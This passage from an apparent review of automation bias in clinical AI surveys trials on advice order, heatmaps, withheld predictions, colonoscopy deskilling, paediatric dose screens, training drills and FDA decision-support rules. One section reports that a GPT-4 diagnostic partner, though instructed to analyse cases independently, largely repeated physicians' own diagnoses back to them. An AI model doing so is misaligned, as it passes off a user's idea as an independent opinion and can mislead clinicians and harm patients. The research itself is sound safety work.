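Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI model's analysis before and after they wrote their own. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Twenty-seven saw the model's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them. The model could also set the two analyses side by side and comment on each.

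Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who first worked without it scored 75%, then 82% after seeing it. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

Answering first took longer, averaging 688 seconds a case against 631. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to a ward round of 20 patients.

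These results do not show which order protects better against wrong advice, because the researchers did not plant errors in the advice. The model alone averaged 87%, so a physician who followed it more closely would usually score higher. If seeing the advice first makes physicians defer to it more, their scores would rise in this trial but fall with a program that was often wrong.

The trial also exposed a weakness in the second-opinion design. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the model had received them, but only 3% when it had not, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer. A paediatrician who types that she suspects asthma may therefore get her own idea back and mistake it for an independent opinion. Everett and colleagues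 did not test the obvious remedy, which is to have the model produce its analysis before it receives hers and to keep that analysis hidden until she has answered.

A study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, compared showing radiologists a program's advice before and after their own reading, with some of the advice deliberately wrong. According to AuntMinnieEurope's news report *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists graded 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the program's recommendations by one category without telling them. When the wrong advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct grade to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

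Answering before they saw the advice therefore gave these readers hardly any protection. Physicians who used the dermatology assistant CORA also answered first, and they abandoned about 35% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The true share of correct grades abandoned in Milan may have been higher than 33.9%, because a reader whose first grade was wrong had no correct grade to abandon.

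Older research gives more support to having professionals answer first. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of computer-aided detection, an earlier type of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In one study, a poor program harmed radiologists' performance more when its marks were available immediately than when they appeared only after the radiologists had looked for themselves. In another, radiologists with immediate marks read faster than they did without software but found fewer cancers.

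Even if giving a first answer does not protect the professional, recording it lets the hospital compare first and final answers and calculate the two rates of reliance, which ordinary software logs do not allow. A telephone nurse would need a few seconds to choose an urgency level before opening the protocol. Working out an infusion rate by hand takes much longer, so a hospital might ask for it only where mistakes are most common or most dangerous.

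### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation can help a user reject wrong advice if it exposes a flaw she can recognise. For example, a program might report leaked air while its heatmap highlights a plastic drain. A user who lacks the skill to spot the flaw may take the explanation as further evidence that the program is right, as physicians did with citations that seemed to support CORA's wrong answers.

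In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused adult patients' breathing failure, and were right 73.0% of the time without software. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see model predictions with or without an explanation based on the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one with a systematic bias.

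| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) is also compatible with no recovery or with recovery of more than half.

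A larger effect appeared in a 2024 experiment with 220 American physicians, but only when the advice was correct. The physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes drawn around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. The other group saw a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray.

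| Advice | Right diagnoses with boxes | Right diagnoses with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong whichever explanation the physicians saw, and the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant. It is unclear how much the advice contributed to these errors, because nobody diagnosed the same X-rays without advice or with unexplained advice. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes seem to have made the advice more convincing without helping physicians to judge it. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the groups, so a hospital could not have discovered the effect by asking them.

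Pesapane's heatmaps worked much better. With them, the six radiologists followed wrong advice in 32 of 180 cases (17.8%) when the advice came first, down from 36.1%. When it came second, they abandoned a correct grade 17.2% of the time, down from 33.9%. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. Even the most experienced made a biased decision in about one in six manipulated cases.

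There are two reasons to doubt that heatmaps halve automation bias. All readers worked alone first, then with the program, and finally with the program and heatmaps, so by the last round they had already seen the same mammograms twice. The sessions were at least a month apart, but readers may still have remembered difficult images or grown suspicious of the advice. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 also implies a smaller benefit than the raw counts do, since it would lower a rate of 36.1% only to about 24%.

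The way the researchers created the errors may matter too. They changed the program's recommendation by one category after it had analysed the image. If the heatmap still came from the original analysis, it might not have matched the altered recommendation, and an alert reader could have noticed. When a real program makes a mistake, its heatmap usually comes from the same analysis.

However, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations, suggests that such a mismatch can also do harm. Correct explanations misled users into agreeing with wrong advice, and inaccurate explanations made users do worse with correct advice. Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the advice. No designer can guarantee this match, because a program that could detect its wrong answers would already withhold them.

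Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues made a fairer comparison than Pesapane's by randomly assigning radiologists to different explanations. In two linked experiments, 92 radiologists judged 15 mammogram examinations. The program made one suggestion for each breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, others could open a heatmap, and others could also open a list of features such as the shape and density of a mass. Radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions whatever explanations they had. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, and participants had to click a button to see them, so the experiments do not rule out that better or more prominent heatmaps would help.

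Research on explanations is plentiful but often weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a program's predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the further gain was not statistically significant. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust. High trust ratings are not a reason to buy a product, because the boxes in the 2024 experiment also increased trust in wrong advice.

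Written reasoning from a language model may help more than heatmaps. In an experiment with radiologists, a step-by-step explanation raised diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% compared with no model, and by 7.2% compared with the model's answer alone. But if a model is usually right, anything that makes it more persuasive will raise average accuracy. To find out whether the reasoning also helps radiologists catch errors, researchers would have to report results separately for the cases where the model was wrong.

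### Withholding doubtful advice

In selective prediction, the software withholds advice when its confidence is low, so that the advice cannot mislead the user, and leaves the decision to them. Usually, the program gives each answer a confidence score and hides any answer that scores below a threshold set by the designer. Bokov and colleagues cite work that applies the method to medical text, so it could also suit language models.

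Until recently, most evidence for selective prediction came from simulations, including one in a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on suppressing AI advice to reduce automation bias. Researchers collected separate decisions from people and a program on the same cases, then calculated how accurate the pair would be if the person's decision counted whenever the program withheld its own. The calculation assumes that a doctor who knows the program has withheld its advice decides as she would without any program.

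Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The patients were again adults with breathing failure, who might need antibiotics, diuretics, steroids, a combination or none of these. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with a program that scored how likely each of the three diseases was. Half the clinicians saw every score. For the rest, the program replaced doubtful scores with the message "the model defers to you", and they had to tick a box before continuing to confirm that the program might or might not have predicted the disease.

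The table covers only decisions for which the program's prediction was in the doubtful group. About 89% of those predictions were wrong.

| | No software | Doubtful predictions displayed | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment they had caused, but it did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians left out 42% of needed treatments when the program withheld its prediction, about the same as when they saw mostly wrong predictions, and well above the 31% they left out when working alone. The paper's title says selective prediction increases false negatives, which is true only in comparison with having no software.

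Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, despite having ticked the box, or that the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. In either case, some participants seem to have given less weight to a disease because the program had not scored it, which closely resembles an omission error. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation found that withholding advice reduced harm, but its program showed either all of its predictions or none, so users had no partial list to distract them.

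Clinicians with previous experience of decision support did better. Withholding advice restored their accuracy completely, and the share of needed treatments they left out was only 2 percentage points higher than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points higher for clinicians without such experience. This may mean that people can learn what the message means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the experiment to test such differences.

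The experiment has three limitations. Every participant treated the three patients without software first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with the baseline. After collecting the data, the researchers found a problem with how the survey had selected some cases. The main analysis compared each form of advice with no software, so the five-point advantage of withholding predictions over displaying them was not tested for significance.

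More important for hospitals, the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A program in use can rely only on its own estimates of uncertainty. Suppose it makes 1,000 dose recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and withholds the 100 with the highest uncertainty. Even if those 100 include 12 of the errors, the other 88 are correct, so 88% of the withheld recommendations are right, compared with 11% of the withheld predictions in the experiment. The remaining eight errors still appear, and they may now look more trustworthy because the program didn't withhold them.

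In children's care, the extra missed treatment could be the most serious harm. If a program withholds its estimate of pneumonia for a three-month-old because its training data included few infants, a doctor might take the missing estimate as mild reassurance. The baby might then go without antibiotics, even though withholding the estimate was correct.

### Wording, placement, confidence and forced pauses

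The review by Goddard and colleagues identified several smaller design choices that might reduce automation bias: where the advice appears on the screen, whether the program shows an up-to-date confidence level with it, and whether it gives information or a recommendation. If the program displays "This child had paracetamol two hours ago", the nurse still has to decide what to do, whereas she can follow the recommendation "Give 180 mg" without thinking about the last dose. The review drew on several fields, so these ideas are promising for clinical screens but not settled.

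Newer experiments add most to what is known about displaying the software's confidence. In the 2024 chest X-ray study, each piece of advice came with a confidence level between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with typical examples only if the displayed confidence was high. Radiologists did better with boxes only if it was low. But the researchers had chosen the levels at random, so they did not indicate whether the advice was right. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists and other physicians react differently to displayed confidence, but not whether either group would benefit from a confidence level that reflected how likely the advice was to be right.

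The confidence level a program displays must match how often the program is right, so that advice shown with 90% confidence is correct about nine times in ten. For children, it must also match how often the program is right in the child's own age group. A program might be right nine times in ten across all patients but only seven times in ten for newborns, and a doctor treating a newborn would then be better off without the 90% figure.

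Designers also choose the threshold at which a program raises a warning. Readers in the Nottingham study of breast screening missed far more of the cancers that the program had not marked. According to AuntMinnie, the findings show the need to choose such thresholds carefully. A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but produces more false marks, which take time to dismiss and may eventually cause alert fatigue.

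What the program displays when it gives no warning deserves as much care. A blank space beside a newborn's dose could mean that the program checked the dose and found no problem, or that it has no rule for the drug at that age. A message such as "not checked" would distinguish the two. The clinicians who misread "the model defers to you" show that even an explicit message needs testing on the people who will see it.

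A forced pause makes the user wait, type a reason or acknowledge a warning before continuing, and is meant to give her time to think. No experiment described here randomly assigned clinicians to a pause of a fixed length, but there is reason to doubt that forced pauses work. Having to acknowledge AI Consult's red warnings made little difference to the Kenyan officers before their coaching, and some of the students in Lyell and colleagues' study overrode correct alerts even though they had to type a reason.

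Spending more time on the advice does not guarantee better judgement either. When the advice was wrong, physicians in the 2024 experiment spent an average of 23.5 seconds on it with a typical example and 19.6 seconds with boxes. The extra four seconds did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Short pauses also add up. UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 alerts a month in 2013. A compulsory ten-second wait on each would have taken 83 hours of their time a month, mostly on alerts that did not matter. The same wait on only the 100 most dangerous orders would have taken about 17 minutes.

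### More discerning or just more doubtful

A design that makes people resist wrong advice may simply have made them resist advice. The invented nurse from the first section shows how costly this can be. With adoption and retention rates of 65%, she gets 88.6 cases in 100 right. Suppose the hospital adds a banner warning that the program makes mistakes. She becomes warier, so her adoption rate falls to 50% and her retention rate rises to 80%. Her score is now

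73 + 17 × 0.50 + 7 × 0.80 = 87.1

With the banner, she accepts fewer of the program's errors but makes more mistakes overall. Even if the banner stopped her from ever giving up a right answer, she would score 88.5, slightly less than without it. The program corrects her in 17 cases and misleads her in at most 7, so losing a point of adoption lowers her score about 2.4 times as much as gaining a point of retention raises it. The banner could still be worthwhile if the program's errors are much more dangerous than hers.

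By this test, the typical examples in the 2024 experiment did badly. Compared with boxes, they made physicians slower and less willing to accept correct advice, with no clear improvement when the advice was wrong. Pesapane's heatmaps did well. Readers resisted more wrong advice, and their accuracy on unaltered recommendations reached 90.1%, compared with 86.2% when they worked alone. If an experiment that randomises the order of the rounds finds the same result, it will be the best evidence that a design can make clinicians better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

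In the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, estimates of clinicians' diagnostic accuracy were slightly better with explanations, for both the standard and the biased model. Explanations therefore probably did not make clinicians reject good advice, but they did not reliably protect them from bad advice. No experiment has yet compared professionals who answer before seeing the software's advice with those who see it first, and reported for both groups how often they reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

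General warnings may not make users more doubtful of software's advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed each radiologist a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its strengths, or both. The videos had little effect on how far the radiologists followed the AI's suggestions.

### A dose screen for a toddler

Suppose a nurse in a children's clinic looks up a dose of paracetamol for a two-year-old. The table shows a screen that would give her something to check. The figures are for illustration only.

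| Element | What the screen displays | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and date | 12.0 kg, weighed today at 09:40 | Inferred from incidents with wrong weights |
| Units | 180 mg, which is 7.5 mL of the 24 mg/mL liquid | Inferred from the Septra overdose |
| Calculation | 12.0 kg × 15 mg/kg = 180 mg | Inferred from the theory that easier checks get done |
| Permitted range | 120 to 180 mg, with an alert outside it | Alerts tested on medical students with adult-style cases; displaying the range is inferred |
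| What the software cannot know | "When did the child last have paracetamol, including at home?" | Inferred |
| When there is no rule | "Dose not checked for this age. Ring the pharmacist." | Withholding advice tested on adults' clinicians; this wording is inferred |

Most of the screen is untested. The experiments on explanations used images and diagnoses, not dose calculations. There is good reason to expect a dose calculation to work better than a heatmap, because the nurse can verify every step of it, but none of the experiments described here measured whether it does.

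The calculation could also mislead her if somebody had entered the weight in pounds. The screen would then display 26.5 kg × 15 mg/kg = 398 mg, with a permitted range to match. This combination of a sound explanation and wrong advice misled users in the *Fool Me Once?* study. The weight therefore needs an independent check. For instance, the program could compare it with the normal range for the child's age and ask for a second weighing if it is far outside that range.

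Such a check would sometimes flag children who really are very light or very heavy. If the program flags weights outside the range that covers 98% of children of that age, about 199 of every 10,000 weighings will trigger a false flag. If another 50 of those 10,000 weights are in the wrong unit and the program flags them all, about one flag in five will mark a real error. That would be a far higher share of useful alerts than in the Seoul emergency department, where only 28 of the 382 alerts that reviewers examined were relevant.

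The date matters most in schools, where a recorded weight may be a year old. Children usually grow, so an old weight tends to produce too small a dose. If the toddler had reached 14 kilograms since the last weighing, 180 milligrams would be about 13 milligrams per kilogram, still within the permitted range. The error is more dangerous when a child has lost weight through illness, because the dose is then too large.

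The question about the last dose requires a time, so the nurse would need to speak to the parent or look at the chart, unless she guessed. A box marked "I have checked for other doses" would be quicker, but a hurried nurse could tick it without asking anyone. In the experiment on selective prediction, clinicians who ticked a box to confirm a statement did not always act on it. To limit the extra work, the program could show the question only for medicines for which a repeated dose is dangerous.

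For the riskiest drugs, the program could also have the nurse enter her own figure for the dose before it displays its recommendation. The Milan results suggest that she might still abandon her own figure for a wrong recommendation. But a large difference between the two figures would at least be visible before the child received the drug, and the program could require a pharmacist to resolve it.

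A hospital could test the whole screen in a simulation before using it on patients. It would randomly assign nurses to the old or the new version and give both groups the same cases, some with a planted wrong weight or a missing earlier dose. The cases should also include children whose correct weights look wrong, such as an unusually heavy toddler, so that nurses who simply distrusted the screen would not score well. The hospital should also time both groups, because nurses with six children waiting may not use a screen that adds a minute to every dose.

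## Tests of training and of practice without the software

A hospital that cannot change its software can still warn the people who use it about automation bias, teach them where a particular program fails, let them see it fail in a simulation, or have them practise without it. Researchers have seldom tested any of these measures on clinicians, and seemingly never on school nurses.

### Warnings and accountability

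In 2017, Lyell and colleagues concluded that attempts to reduce automation bias had shown little success. They cited human-factors experiments on teaching people about the bias, prompting them to check, exposing them to automation failures and making them accountable for their decisions, but gave no figures for the size of any effect. They also cited one of these experiments, by Bahner and colleagues, as evidence that people who check more follow wrong advice less often. A measure that increases checking could therefore be worthwhile even if some bias remains.

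Later results on general warnings, the cheapest measure, are mixed. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a video about the pitfalls of medical AI hardly changed how far radiologists followed the AI's suggestions. The trial in Pakistan cannot show whether its AI-literacy course helped, because every physician had taken it. *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports a more hopeful result. Colonoscopy researchers cite it as a sign that such nudges might restore critical thinking, in an exchange of letters with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

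A warning also cannot give people knowledge they lack. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results. A nurse who does not know a drug's usual dose may distrust the program and still be unable to tell that its figure is wrong.

*Risks of automation in medicine* (Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard, 2026) compares the software to a second worker. Psychologists have found that people try less hard when they believe they have a partner, and feel less responsible when somebody else could act. If this explains automation bias, accountability should reduce it, because a nurse who expects to justify her decisions should put more effort into checking the software's advice.

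Penda Health's ranking of its Kenyan clinical officers held them to account for responding to the program's warnings. To improve judgement, though, a clinic would have to hold staff to account for whether the final decision was right, including when they had followed the software.

### Teaching where a program fails, and letting people see it fail

A lesson about one program can teach its users specifically what to look for. For example, a pharmacist might tell ward staff that the dose checker has no newborn rules for six drugs, so a blank space beside one of them doesn't mean a newborn's dose was checked. No published experiment appears to have tested such lessons on clinicians.

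The hospital would first need to know where its program fails. Fournel and colleagues write that researchers rarely test whether a model does worse for some groups of patients, and that without such tests users cannot know which patients it can safely assess. A hospital may have to compile its own list of failures from incident reports and test cases.

Experiencing failures might make the lesson more memorable. Lee and colleagues have published a free training website alongside their experiment on newborns' abdominal X-rays. It simulates both reliable and error-prone advice, and they say it is meant to inoculate clinicians against automated errors. They have not reported any test of whether it works.

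The training site's effect may depend on how bad its faulty advice is. In the experiment, the error-injected model detected 40% of the cases of leaked air and correctly cleared 47% of the other X-rays, which is worse than chance. Someone who practised with such advice could score well by rejecting most of it, and might then reject good advice at work. The planted errors may also differ from those of a well-trained model. To evaluate the site, researchers would need to test learners on new X-rays with a different model's errors, and measure how much good advice they still accepted.

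### A fall in detection after software arrived

The main argument for practising unaided is that people who leave a task to software may lose their skill at it, which is called deskilling. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines an adult's bowel with a camera. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

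In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only the colonoscopies done without the software, in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

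| Centre | Detection rate before | Detection rate after, without the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |
| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69. More of the later patients were men, and men have more adenomas, so this should have raised the rate.

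However, the doctors' work also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of those with the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons not in the records, or the doctors may have rushed more. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel. She also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without the software were chosen purely by chance.

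The examinations done with the software give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such software raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the detection rate with the software should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%. They suggest that the doctors had become worse at detection and the software made up for only part of the loss. A change in the patients or the pace of work would produce the same figures.

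The fall was also very uneven across centres. Centre 2 hardly changed, while centres 1 and 3 account for about four-fifths of the missing detections. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. It would explain the overall fall only if the combined rate for the four centres had been unusually high in the first three months.

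Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. They may have looked less carefully on days without the software because they had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Van de Sande and colleagues offer a kinder interpretation, skill reallocation, in which doctors give less attention to what the software does well and more to other parts of the examination. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which fits that idea, but the study did not measure whether the doctors did anything else better.

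### After the software is removed

In the Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

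| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. Their detection rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the doctors who found the most polyps did a larger share of the final examinations. When the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of detection were almost the same as before (odds ratio 1.03). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval includes a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software had not helped the experienced doctors, so perhaps they had never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

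Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true if the effect is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software did not decline after its introduction. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result a reassuring signal, but doctors can improve over three years of practice for many reasons, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill.

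There is therefore some evidence that doctors look less carefully when software they are used to is off, but little evidence that they lose the underlying ability. Less careful work would still matter on a children's ward. A nurse whose dose calculator fails for one evening is in the same position as the Polish doctors, because she has relied on it all week and will do so again the next day.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the software off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. No published experiment appears to have tested such practice as a remedy. Fournel and colleagues support the general worry about automation with simulator research, which found that it weakened airline pilots' ability to make complex decisions. Landing a plane is quite different from checking a child's dose, so this research gives hospitals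 a reason to test unaided practice but doesn't prove that it would help.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

A trainee who has always had a dose calculator may never learn to estimate a dose herself, a risk Lee and colleagues call never-skilling. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would miss this, because her unaided performance might be equally poor both times. Researchers would have to compare trainees who learned with the software to trainees who learned without it, or test everyone against a fixed standard.

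Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied three doctors who learned colonoscopy with detection software and three who learned without it, all under supervision. They compared the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor then did without supervision or the software. Those trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and seem to have spent about a minute longer on the inspection. Perhaps they had learned to look thoroughly from the software's frequent marks.

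This result is less firm than the 6,000 patients suggest, because there were only six doctors and their training was not randomised. Even if all three doctors in one group had outperformed all three in the other, six equally well-trained doctors would fall into that order by chance one time in 20. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect from never-skilling. Fournel and colleagues also mention a study in which trainees in prenatal ultrasound reached the required standard in fewer training cycles with an automated system.

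In both tasks, the software can mark something in an image that the trainee then sees for herself. She would learn much less from a dose calculator that displays only "180 mg". A paediatric trainee might therefore learn more by working out the dose first and comparing it with the calculator's, at least until she can reliably recognise an implausible dose.

An experienced hospital nurse who moves to a school may be good at recognising a seriously ill child, but could lose that skill because she sees so few, whatever software she uses. Occasional refresher cases make sense for her. A school secretary who stands in for her has no such skill to refresh, and needs to learn which signs mean she should ring the nurse or an ambulance regardless of the flow chart.

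### A drill for a clinic or school nursing team

A children's clinic or a group of school nurses could spend about an hour on a simple exercise based on these studies, though nobody has tested it in this form.

1. Someone who will not take part writes 20 short cases with agreed answers, based on the team's own work, and adds a recommendation to each.
2. Sixteen recommendations are right and four are wrong. Two of the four advise something harmful, such as paracetamol for a child who had a full dose an hour ago. The other two give false reassurance, such as no warning for a boy with hives who has begun to wheeze.
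3. Each person answers all 20 cases alone and hands in the answers.
4. Each person then sees the recommendations and answers again, knowing that some may be wrong but not how many.
5. The organiser calculates the team's adoption rate for correct advice and retention rate for correct judgement.
6. The team discusses the four wrong recommendations and what could have exposed them, and then any right ones that people refused.

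The cases should be on paper or in a test copy of the software, so that no invented child ends up in the real records. For secretaries and other stand-ins, "ring the nurse" should count as correct whenever it would keep the child safe.

Having people answer before they see the software's advice makes it possible to measure the two rates. Calculating both keeps a team from scoring well just by distrusting all advice. Trainees' results may need separate analysis, because in the radiography experiment by Rainey and colleagues, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants but by 9.6 points among students.

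One person's score is very weak evidence because it rests on so few cases. Suppose a nurse answers 80% of cases correctly on her own. She will be right at first in about three of the four cases with wrong advice, and only those count towards her retention rate. If she keeps two of those three answers, her rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 94%. Her adoption rate will also rest on about three cases, those she first got wrong among the 16 with correct advice.

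A nurse's score is unreliable even if her first answer is right in all four cases. The table compares two such nurses, one who would keep 65% of her right answers in the long run and one who would keep 90%.

| Right answers kept | Chance for the 65% nurse | Chance for the 90% nurse |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 18% | 66% |
| 3 | 38% | 29% |
| 2 | 31% | 5% |
| 0 or 1 | 13% | Less than 1% |

The nurse who is more easily misled has nearly a one in five chance of a perfect score, and about one time in three the other nurse will score no higher than she does. A manager who used these scores to decide who needed retraining would often pick the wrong person.

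Published research can have the same problem. Pedersen and colleagues count three of their less experienced doctors as deskilled. One of the three found polyps in 22 of 96 patients (22.9%) before the software was introduced and in 3 of 17 (17.6%) after it was removed. Finding a polyp in one more patient would have raised the later rate to 23.5%.

Pooling the team's results gives a much more precise estimate. If 15 people each see the same four wrong recommendations, and each is right at first in 80% of cases, the team will have given about 48 right answers before seeing the wrong advice. If they keep 32 of those answers, the rate is again 67%, but the confidence interval narrows to between 53% and 78%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because one very persuasive error could mislead most of the team.

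The organiser can reduce this problem by preparing both right and wrong advice for eight of the cases. Half the team would see wrong advice on four of them, and the other half would see wrong advice on the other four. The team could then compare answers to the same case with right and with wrong advice. Repeating the drill every few months with new cases would also help.

The organiser should also tell everyone afterwards that one wrong recommendation in five is far more than they should expect at work. Otherwise, the drill could teach them to ignore a program that is nearly always right.

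To find out whether the drill works, several clinics could randomise staff to do it now or later, then test both groups on new cases three months after the first group's session. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the retention rate from 65% to 80%, each group would need about 135 decisions in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. At about three such decisions per person, each group would need more than 40 people, and more still because they would all judge the same cases.

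## The professional's duty and power to refuse advice

A nurse who has learned to spot a program's errors can protect a child only if she is free to act on what she sees. American and European rules leave the final decision to the professional, so she has a duty to judge the advice. The rules are less clear about who must give her the time, information and permission to refuse it.

### Four conditions in American law

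The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from the legal definition of a device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program must meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or monitor.
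2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives or supports recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A program that estimates bone age from an X-ray fails the first condition, while an alert about a drug allergy can meet all four. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), by two FDA officials, explains that a program that sounds an alarm when it detects sepsis from a patient's record remains a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. A deterioration alarm on a children's ward would probably remain a device for the same reason.

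The fourth condition makes the human check part of the law. If a program meets all four conditions, the FDA does not review it as a device, and the professional may be the main safeguard against its errors.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the intended patients, explaining in plain language how the program works, and pointing out missing or unexpected data. It also recommends that they describe the data behind the program in enough detail for a professional to judge whether it represents her patients. A doctor treating a three-month-old could then find out whether the developers had tested the program on infants. But developers may put much of this in the accompanying documents instead of on the screen. The condition concerns what the software allows a professional to do, so a program keeps its exemption even if a busy nurse never opens the explanation.

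### What changed in 2026

FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version that critics said added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

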